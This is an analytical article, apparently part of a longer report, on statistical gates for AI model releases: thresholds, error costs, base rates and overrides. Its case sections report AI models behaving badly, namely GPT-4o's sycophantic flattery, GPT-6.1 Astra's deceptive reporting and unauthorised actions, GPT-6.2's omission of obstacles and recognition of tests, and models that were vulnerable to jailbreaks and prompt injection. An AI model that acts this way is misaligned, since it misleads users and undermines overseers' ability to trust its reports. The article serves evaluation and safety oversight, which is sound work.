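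An anchor has the weakness that Feng and colleagues found. If the fourth release lowers the unsafe rate to 1%, later releases could return to 3% and still pass against the old anchor. The developer can move the anchor whenever a version proves safer, but should first measure that version again on new prompts, because the best score so far probably owes something to luck. Comparisons with an anchor also need more prompts as the versions diverge, because more prompts flip. The grader may also score the two versions differently because of their writing styles, and a company that rents its model may lose access to the anchor when the provider withdraws it.

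A cumulative error budget limits the risk that one of many candidates at the margin passes by luck. It does not prevent creep when the gate compares each candidate only with the previous version, because approving a candidate 0.9 points worse then doesn't count as an error. The policy that Feng and colleagues tested works because it counts an approval as an error if the candidate is unacceptable compared with *any* earlier approved version.

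The budget also makes verdicts harder to compare, because two candidates with the same results could get different decisions if one arrived after the team had used most of its budget. A budget that has to last forever leaves almost nothing for each new candidate, so the simulations used a moving window. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy in use between reviews.

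Fresh prompts address selection and adaptation, but their scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old prompts. If the unsafe rate was 2.0% on last year's prompts and 2.6% on this year's, the model may have become less safe or the prompts may be harder. The developer can still compare the baseline and the candidate for the release decision by running both on the new prompts. Tracking changes over a longer period requires running the anchor on them too, which means three runs per prompt instead of two. The extra run takes little compute for single questions but a lot for agents.

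Replacing only part of the suite at each release takes less work than replacing all of it, and comparing the two parts shows when the old prompts no longer give a reliable unsafe rate. Suppose the candidate has an unsafe rate of 0.6% on the old prompts, and the developer adds 500 new ones. If the old prompts were still a good guide, about three of the new outputs would be unsafe, and the probability of ten or more would be about 0.1%. The new prompts might simply be harder, so the developer should also test a version of the model from before it was trained to fix failures on the old prompts. If that version fails about equally often on the old and new prompts, the candidate's gap comes from that training.

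Fresh prompts for rare and severe harms are hard to obtain because each one may come from a real incident. Developers can withhold some incidents from the people who train the model and use them only at the release gate, but the next version may then repeat a known failure. For the most dangerous failures, it is better to fix the known case at once and write new prompts that test the same weakness, even if the score on the old prompts can no longer serve as evidence.

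## Setting the blocking threshold from the costs of each error

Most of the gates described so far use a 5% error rate. A developer who can estimate how bad each kind of error would be can use those estimates to set the threshold instead.

### Comparing expected costs

Let *P* be the probability that the candidate has regressed, given the test results. Let *C*F be the cost of a false alarm and *C*M the cost of a missed regression. Releasing the candidate has an expected cost of *P* × *C*M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*F. Blocking is cheaper when

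*P* > *C*F / (*C*F + *C*M)

If a missed regression costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the blocking threshold is a 1/21, or 4.8%, probability of a regression. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle for classifiers, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If blocking costs the same whether or not the candidate has regressed, the threshold is *C*F / *C*M, or exactly 5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) proves this version for software that either acts on a model's answer or passes it to a person. The proof requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the answers given a 10% chance of being wrong really are wrong.

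This 5% threshold applies to the probability that a particular candidate has regressed, which depends partly on how common regressions are. It differs from a 5% significance level, which limits how often the gate blocks candidates that haven't changed.

In the running example, the estimated rise is 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.30, and the margin is 1 point. Suppose the true changes in past updates followed a bell curve centred on zero, and 5% were rises of more than 1 point. With that distribution as the prior, *P* is about 2.7%, so the developer should release the candidate. With a flat prior, which treats every possible rise as equally likely, *P* is 9.1% and the developer should block it.

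The 9.1% is also the p-value from the non-inferiority test. With a flat prior, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level is therefore the same as the cost rule with a missed regression counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A difference test at the 5% level blocks only when the probability of a rise is above 95%, which makes sense if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed regression.

Bhardwaj proposes a Bayesian gate for agents that fails a candidate when *P* is above 1 − *α* and passes it when *P* is below *β*. With his usual rates of 5% for *α* and 10% for *β*, the result is inconclusive when *P* is from 10% to 95%. If the baseline stays in use after an inconclusive result, the real blocking threshold is 10%, which implies a cost ratio of nine. If the developer releases inconclusive candidates, the threshold is 95%.

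### Base rates

The *base rate* is the share of all candidates reaching the gate that have regressed. Suppose it is 5%, and the gate has a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. On average, 50 of every 1,000 candidates have regressed, and the gate blocks 40 of them. It also blocks 47.5 of the other 950, so about 54% of the candidates it blocks have not regressed.

| Base rate | False alarms among blocked candidates | Regressions among released candidates |
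|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 54% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 36% | 2.3% |
| 42% | 8% | 13% |

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, used the same arithmetic to argue that scientists who treat p = 0.05 as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* replied that the error rate depends on what share of the tested hypotheses are true. If 55% are true, only about 5% of significant results are false.

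Published base rates mostly come from website experiments. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists success rates from 33% at Microsoft to 8% for Airbnb's search team, which imply that 5.9% to 26.4% of significant improvements are false positives. The 42% in the table is the share of experiments that Spotify rolls back, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026), a post on the blog of Spotify's own testing product. The figure seems to include features that failed to help, so the share that did harm may be lower.

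Blocking is the better choice even when 54% of this gate's alarms are false, because a blocked candidate then has a 46% probability of having regressed, almost ten times the 4.8% threshold. If only 1% of candidates regress, the probability after an alarm is still 14%. Ignoring this gate's alarms makes sense only if fewer than about 1 in 320 candidates regress. If more than about 19% regress, a pass from this gate isn't enough to justify a release, and the developer needs a more powerful test.

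An alarm is also weaker evidence when the result is close to the cut-off. If 5% of candidates have regressed, a candidate exactly at the cut-off has about a 12% chance of having regressed, compared with 46% for the average blocked candidate.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend estimating base rates from past experiments. If the gate's error rates are known, the base rate is

(share of candidates blocked − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

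A developer that has blocked 4 of its last 40 candidates would estimate a base rate of (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 7%. But a 95% interval for the share blocked runs from 4% to 23%, so the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 24%. Few AI developers have released enough versions to narrow this range much, whereas website companies run thousands of experiments.

### What each error costs

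A false alarm delays the release and can lose the developer sales or customers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety put it at a competitive disadvantage. Smaller expenses include rerunning the tests and paying people to read the flagged outputs.

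False alarms can also make staff trust the gate less, as flaky tests do. This loss of trust won't appear in any budget, but it makes the next real regression more likely to get through. In *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022), 335 professional developers rated lost trust and wasted time as worse effects of flaky tests than the computing cost of reruns.

A missed regression harms users until someone notices it and switches back to the old version. Switching back can't undo the harm already done. For example, if the model has explained how to make a weapon, people who saw the explanation can still use it.

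Suppose a week's delay, the reruns and the review cost $500,000. A regression of 1 point over a million prompts like those in the suite adds 10,000 unsafe outputs. If each does $1,000 of harm on average, a missed regression costs $10 million and the ratio is 20. Two changes to these assumptions would raise the threshold a lot:

- If monitoring catches the regression after a tenth of the traffic, it costs $1 million. The ratio falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%. Monitoring isn't free, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.
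- If the candidate contains a safety fix, a delay leaves users exposed to the old problem. If that exposure does $4.5 million of harm, a false alarm costs $5 million and the threshold is again 33%. Blocking is then not automatically the cautious choice.

The rule also treats rises of 1.1 points and 10 points as equally bad. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) instead makes the cost of a wrong decision proportional to the size of the effect, and adds a fixed cost for every launch, such as maintenance. In its simulations, where 70% of the new variants had no effect, methods that required evidence before launching had lower total costs once the launch cost was more than a few percent of a typical real effect.

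### Stricter thresholds and larger suites

With a fixed test suite, the developer can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other, but a larger suite can reduce both. The table assumes that 5% of candidates are a full point worse, the rest are unchanged, and 1.8% of prompts flip. Costs are per 1,000 candidates, where a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed regression costs 20.

| False alarm rate | Missed, 1,110 prompts | Cost | Missed, 2,000 prompts | Cost | Missed, 4,000 prompts | Cost |
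|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 447 | 16% | 166 | 0.8% | 18 |
| 5% | 20% | 248 | 4.6% | 93 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 11% | 10% | 209 | 1.8% | 122 | under 0.1% | 105 |
| 20% | 5% | 240 | 0.6% | 196 | under 0.1% | 190 |

The false alarm rate that minimizes expected cost is about 11% with 1,110 prompts, 5% with 2,000 and 1% with 4,000. The usual 5% is right for the 2,000-prompt suite by coincidence. A developer that uses 5% for all three suites in effect treats a missed regression as 7 times as costly as a false alarm with 1,110 prompts, 20 times with 2,000 and about 550 times with 4,000.

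Mudge, Baker and colleagues make this criticism of science's fixed 5% level in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (2012). They propose choosing the smallest effect that matters, then setting the significance level that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by cost and by prior probability if those are known. They suggest treating the errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to, as there usually is for a safety gate.

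Researchers have done similar calculations for drug approval and A/B testing. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* used data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the significance level that minimized expected harm was 27.9%, compared with the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was stricter than 2.5%. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, found from eBay's data that a 5% level may be too strict in some settings, though they suspect that the strictness partly compensates for teams testing the same idea repeatedly.

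In the table, going from 2,000 to 4,000 prompts lowers the expected cost from 93 to 18 units per 1,000 candidates, a saving of 0.075 units per candidate. When a false alarm costs $500,000, the extra prompts are worth running if they cost less than about $37,500 per candidate.

### The AGO gate

The gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, from October 2026, uses the probability of a regression directly. An IT consulting firm runs it on clients' systems for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents that software has looked up. It works like this:

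1. Each answer goes through fixed checks (for example, whether the system found the required document), then rules against problems such as leaked personal data, then a language model that grades it.
2. The answer gets one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. A missing document or a malformed grade can never lead to "promote".
3. For each category of question, a *beta-binomial* rule estimates the share of answers that earn "promote". It starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *k* successes in *n* answers, the estimate is a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, so 45 successes in 50 answers give an average of 88%.
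4. The software draws random values from these distributions for the baseline and the candidate, and counts how often the candidate's overall pass rate is more than 3 points lower. That share is the regression risk. The gate blocks at 0.8 or above, asks for manual review at 0.5 or above, and otherwise promotes. A stricter "decision-grade" setting asks for review at 0.4.

The firm must also check the grader for each client before its marks can block anything. Two people independently label at least 100 answers, at least 30% of them from the rarer class. Thirty answers are enough only for a rough check.

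A test on 1,200 answers from a public benchmark showed why the firm requires this. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the grader scores a random good answer above a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing. As graders, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.78. GPT-4.1 nano's outputs were never malformed and its explanations were always plausible, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on expert questions. Both models are old, and the benchmark's labels came from language models, but the same check would work with any grader.

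The gate's own evaluation simulated each setting 1,000 times. The baseline's pass rates in three categories were 90%, 85% and 80%, and the candidate was either 5 points worse, unchanged or 5 points better in all three. The evaluation compared the gate with a naive one that promotes any candidate whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points lower than the baseline's. The table shows how often each gate promoted the candidate, using the decision-grade setting.

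| Questions | Regressed, naive | Regressed, AGO | Unchanged, naive | Unchanged, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 76.6% | 70.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 82.1% | 76.2% |

AGO promoted 22% to 35% of regressed candidates, while the naive gate promoted 29% to 42%. Most of the unchanged candidates AGO held back went to review. It promoted fewer improved candidates than the naive gate, though with 200 questions it promoted 99.4% of them.

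The improvement comes from a stricter threshold, not from extracting more information from the data. With a flat prior, the regression risk is below 0.5 almost exactly when the observed drop is less than 3 points, which is the naive rule. In the simulation, the default threshold of 0.5 promoted 30% to 44% of regressed candidates, no better than the naive gate. With 200 questions, lowering the threshold to 0.4 is roughly the same as lowering the naive gate's limit from a 3-point drop to a 2.1-point drop.

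Both thresholds are also too lenient for the stakes the paper describes. It justifies caution by contrasting a reviewer's time with a production incident, but a threshold of 0.4 makes sense only if the incident is 1.5 times as bad as the review. If the incident is 20 times as bad and the threshold is set to match, a gate using 200 questions would promote about 1% of regressed candidates but only about 22% of unchanged ones. At that ratio, 200 questions are too few to support the decision, whatever the threshold.

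The simulation draws the two runs independently, as the gate assumes. In practice both versions answer the same questions, so their results are correlated. Ignoring the correlation overstates the noise and moves the regression risk towards 0.5, which means more reviews but fewer blocks. *AGO AI Quality Gate* is therefore only partly right to argue that ignoring it is conservative because the gate reviews or blocks more candidates. If the candidate's pass rate is 5 points lower on 200 questions, the gate calculates a risk of about 0.72 and asks for review. With a correlation of 0.6, as in the running example, a paired calculation would give about 0.82, and the gate would block the candidate. The paper lists a paired version as future work.

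The simulation also leaves out the rule for combining individual answers, which sends the whole run to review if a single answer is marked for review. With the simulated pass rates, even a 20-question run has a 95% chance of containing at least one answer that isn't marked "promote". If the firm applied the rule as written, people would review almost every candidate, and the statistical gate would rarely determine the outcome.

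### Are the costs only guesses?

A rough range of costs is often enough to use the formula instead of a fixed 5%, even though nobody can measure what a missed regression costs before it happens. In the running example, with *P* at 2.7%, blocking has the lower expected cost only if a missed regression costs more than 36 times as much as a false alarm. A developer who thinks the ratio is somewhere between 5 and 30 can release the candidate without knowing the exact figure. If the range is 10 to 100, the decision depends on where in that range the ratio falls, and the developer should collect more data. *Cost Curves* (2006) makes a similar point about choosing between two classifiers, where it can be enough to know which side of a crossing point the cost ratio falls on.

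The base rate and the cost ratio also needn't be known separately, because the best rule depends only on their combination (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). A base rate of 5% with a cost ratio of 20 gives the same gate as a base rate of 1% with a ratio of about 104.

A fixed 5% threshold also depends on guesses, as the implied ratios of 7, 20 and 550 show. Still, a calculated threshold can look more certain than it is. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* defends calculated thresholds but concedes that they are less reliable when the assumed prior probabilities are wrong. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* distinguishes two versions of the calculation. One adds up the error costs for a given effect and sample size, and the other also uses the prior probability that the hypothesis is true. The two can give different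 thresholds for the same data.

### Harms too severe to average

If a regression could help someone kill thousands of people, *C*M is so large that it dominates the calculation. With a ratio of one million, the gate should block any candidate with more than a one-in-a-million chance of having regressed. No suite can show that the chance is that low, so the gate would block every candidate, including a copy of the baseline. Every release decision would then depend on small changes in a figure nobody can estimate.

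The fixed limits on severe failures described earlier handle these harms better. The developer first rules out any candidate that exceeds a limit, then compares expected costs among the rest. The limits still have to allow for random variation. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that work on credit decisions. To allow for this variation, the gate accepts a change that breaks up to 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right.

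Another option is a worst-case rule, which keeps the expected cost low whatever the base rate. It sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate times *C*F equals the missed regression rate times *C*M. With 2,000 prompts and a cost ratio of 20, this gives a false alarm rate of about 17% and a missed regression rate of about 0.9%. The expected cost is then 0.17 units per candidate at any base rate. The ordinary 5% gate has an expected cost of 0.09 units if 5% of candidates regress, but 0.41 if 42% do. The worst-case rule therefore protects against a bad estimate of the base rate, and is most useful when a new training method makes past releases a poor guide. It still needs a cost ratio, so it doesn't replace fixed limits for the most severe harms.

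A company that makes many decisions could also limit the total damage from wrong ones. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) proposes a rule for website experiments that caps the proportional loss from wrong switches, whereas a simple false discovery rate would count small and large mistakes equally.

### Choosing the prior

In the running example, the developer should block the candidate with a flat prior but release it with a prior based on past updates. A team that wants to release could therefore look for a prior that leads to that decision.

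Drug regulators face the same problem. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a January post on a statistics blog, introduces new FDA guidance on using Bayesian methods to support a trial's main conclusion about whether a drug works and is safe. A later post, *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), notes that the guidance treats the prior as information from before the study rather than a subjective belief. Others can check a prior based on records, and a team that sets the prior before the test can't adjust it to fit the results.

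AGO uses a flat prior by default, so that the evidence about a candidate comes only from its own test. Clients with a good record of past results can use a different prior, which is saved in a configuration that anyone can inspect. However, a flat prior treats a rise of 50 points as just as plausible as a rise of half a point, which tends to make results from small suites look more alarming than they are.

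A cautious developer could calculate *P* with both priors and release the candidate only if both results are below the threshold. In the running example, the developer would not release yet. With the doubled data, *P* is about 3.0% with the flat prior and 1.0% with the other, so the developer could release at a ratio of 20.

### Who sets the threshold

A regression mostly harms users and bystanders, but the developer usually chooses the threshold. Suppose the harm from a missed regression is 20 times the harm from a mistaken block, and the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed regression. If it counts only its own losses, the ratio falls to 2 and the blocking threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. The developer would then release some models that should be blocked when everyone's losses are counted.

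A fixed error rate also protects less when the party seeking approval has more to gain from it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives the example of a company that knows its drug doesn't work and can pay $10 million for a trial with a 5% chance of approving it anyway. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. Reducing the chance of approval to 0.5% makes applying unprofitable again. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) credits the economist Tetenov with the general result, which bases the error limit on the ratio of the cost of a trial to the profit from approval.

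A release gate can have the same problem inside one company. Suppose testing a candidate costs a team $50,000 and a release is worth $10 million. Even if the candidate has regressed, a 5% chance of passing is worth $500,000, so the team gains by submitting it. To remove the incentive, the gate would have to limit a regressed candidate's chance of passing to below 0.5%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator who chooses a p-value threshold with this behaviour in mind, and checks the model against public data on drug approvals. These models assume applicants who know more than the regulator and care only about profit. That may be too harsh a description of a safety team, but it is probably a fairer one of a company under pressure to launch.

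AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company that has to meet the threshold is also the one changing it, although a rewrite can make the rules stricter. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

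Outside evaluators can check the evidence but don't set the threshold either. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

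A shared standard would also reduce the competitive harm from a false alarm, because rivals would face the same delay. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders proposed common thresholds partly so that companies taking more precautions wouldn't be at a disadvantage. They left open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. Until someone settles those questions, the most a developer can do alone is publish its margin, error limits and assumed cost ratio before it sees the results, so that outsiders can object to those figures rather than to the decision.

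### Overriding a block

Since about half of all alarms can be false, a gate needs some way to release a candidate after a block. Airbnb's system for checking website changes flags about 25 experiments a month for review, and the company stops about five of them, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). Those experiments mostly put commercial metrics at risk, so the low share stopped isn't a good guide for safety gates. In the example with a 5% base rate, 46 of every 100 blocked candidates have regressed. If reviewers released 80 of the 100, matching Airbnb's rate, at least 26 of those released would be regressions.

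An override is justified if the reviewer has learned something that lowers *P*, for example that the grader wrongly marked most of the new failures as unsafe. It may also be justified if *C*F has risen, for example because the candidate fixes a security hole that attackers have just started to use. A launch date doesn't justify an override, because the developer already knew the date when setting the costs. Rydberg warns that teams who wait for the results before deciding what counts as a regression will find a way to explain every one away.

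Rerunning the test until the candidate passes does not justify releasing it either. Suppose a blocked candidate passes a retest on 1,110 new prompts. The probability that it has regressed falls from 46% to 15%, which is still three times the threshold. If it instead passes a test on 4,000 new prompts with a 1% false alarm rate, the probability falls to about 0.7%, and releasing it has the lower expected loss.

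The person who approves an override shouldn't be responsible for meeting the launch date, and should write down the reason and the estimated costs. After release, the developer can compare the unsafe rates of overridden candidates with those of candidates that passed. If the overridden candidates are clearly worse, reviewers are approving too many overrides. If there is no difference after many overrides, the gate is probably too strict, and the developer can use the record to choose a better threshold for later releases.

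## What developers have reported about blocked and missed regressions

Developers rarely publish the margins, error rates or assumed costs behind a release decision. But OpenAI and Anthropic have explained how some regressions reached users, and OpenAI has explained why it called off one release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which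 took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

The update had gone through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests on fixed datasets covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
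- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' concerns and launched the update.

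The assumption that the suite represents the behaviour that matters was wrong. Nothing in the suite measured the behaviour that got worse, so more prompts or a stricter significance level wouldn't have helped. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the A/B test looked at the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good, so the positive result was weak evidence that the model gave good advice.

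OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that the combined changes caused the sycophancy by weakening the reward signal that had kept it in check. Passing results for the parts of an update therefore don't show that the whole update is safe.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, and to block launches on the basis of rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good.

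A rule that lets testers' unease block a launch will cause some false alarms. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 80% of the updates that have regressed and 30% of those that haven't. If 5% of all updates have regressed, an update that makes testers uneasy has about a 12% chance of having regressed. This is well above 4.8%, the threshold for blocking a release if missing a regression is 20 times as bad as blocking a good update. A vague complaint can therefore justify delaying a release, at least until someone writes a test for whatever the testers noticed. A developer could estimate the 80% and 30% figures by recording testers' opinions of every update and checking later which updates turned out badly.

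OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, includes results from the new sycophancy test, on which a lower score is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the new model could have adapted to the test. This is less likely because sycophancy also fell in real use. In early A/B tests, it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

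### Bugs that looked like normal variation

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is about a loss of quality, not of safety. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users complained, but the decline at first looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

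A gate that runs only when a new model is ready would not have run in this case, because the faults were in the systems that serve the model. A pass applies to the model as the developer tested it, and the service users get can change afterwards.

Intermittent faults are also hard to see in an average. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate from 2% to 8%, but only on a platform that handles 10% of requests. The overall rate rises to 2.6%, as in the running example. In a random sample of 200 requests, the expected number of failures would rise from 4 to 5.2, which nobody would notice. In 200 requests sent only to the faulty platform, it would rise from 4 to 16. Developers should therefore record which hardware and software handled each request, and compare the results separately for each.

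A developer can also check whether a result is "normal variation". If it runs the same model on the same suite every day and nothing has changed, the chance that all seven scores in a given week are worse than the usual median is less than 1%.

### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

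The same model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. An agent has to keep going past the first obstacle to be useful, but if it never gives up, it may break a rule to finish the task. A gate therefore needs to measure persistence and staying within limits separately.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. The published accounts don't include the threshold, scores, margins, numbers of runs or error rates. It is also unclear from them whether a rule fixed in advance blocked the model or managers weighed the results afterwards. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the chance that the block was a false alarm. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can detect some declines in how agents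 behave, and that the company will sometimes give up a launch because of one.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found a smaller problem in GPT-6.2, or it may have accepted a larger one. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same test would show which.

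OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, which makes similar scores weaker evidence of similar behaviour. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time and the challenge gets harder. That may be right, but more recognition of tests doesn't by itself show that a model behaves worse with users. Finding out would require evidence from conversations that the model doesn't take for tests.

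An outside group, SecureBio, found a different fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, while testing the model's biological capabilities and safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and tried an early variant with some safeguards switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. Earlier models tested this way had refused requests for help with evading screening, but this one rarely did. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all safeguards in place had refused throughout, so the fault might never have reached users.

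SecureBio received the launch-candidate versions on 6 November, 11 days before the release. The perfect score came on the benchmark that had exposed the fault. If OpenAI adjusted the model with that benchmark's requests in mind, the score is weaker evidence than the same result on new requests would be.

### Declines that did not stop a release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its cards for other models describe several declines that did not prevent a launch. The decline in GPT-6.1 is the only one OpenAI has reported that did.

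| Model | What got worse | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-main) | Hateful threats and sexual exploitation | Released it and promised improvements |
| GPT-5.6 | Going beyond what the user intended | Released it |
| GPT-6 Astra | How well monitors can follow its reasoning | Released it with wider monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within scope and reporting honestly | Did not release it |
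| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mentioning obstacles and resisting jailbreaks | Adjusted its refusals and released it |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

The GPT-5 card gives the most detail about the reasoning. On a set of difficult conversations, gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, in several categories. OpenAI called three of the declines statistically insignificant and attributed them to "natural noise". One of the three was in sexual content involving minors. But a statistically insignificant decline may still be real, and a harm this severe calls for a non-inferiority test with a small margin.

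Two other declines were significant, and OpenAI gave a different reason for accepting each. For hateful threats, it noted that o4-mini, another of its released models, scored about as badly. This changes the baseline after the result is known. If any released model can serve as the baseline, a candidate only has to match the least safe one. For sexual exploitation, OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and found that they broke its policy but were of low severity. This is a better reason because it adds information about how much harm the decline would do. The reason would be stronger if OpenAI had defined low severity before the test and read GPT-4o's unsafe outputs in the same way.

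The card also describes gpt-5-main as close to parity with GPT-4o on jailbreaks. For jailbreaks about violence, the share of safe outputs fell from 95.5% to 94.8%. The results table doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 1,000 for each model and the scores were independent, the fall would be 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 for each, it would be 2.3 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would block the model.

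OpenAI didn't run the safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking run with more computation. It judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be strong proxies. They may be, but OpenAI was still extending a safety argument to a configuration it hadn't tested.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. GPT-5.6 then became the baseline for GPT-6 Astra. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table of these results compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 models. Adding GPT-5.5 would show how much of the improvement was new and how much was a return to the earlier level.

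### How the GPT-6 Astra card compares versions

In the card, OpenAI follows several practices that make a comparison reliable. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests and warns against using scores from older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The table of known jailbreaks includes 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI also reports that one outside test of *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, used 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI wrote some of the alignment tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have adapted to them.

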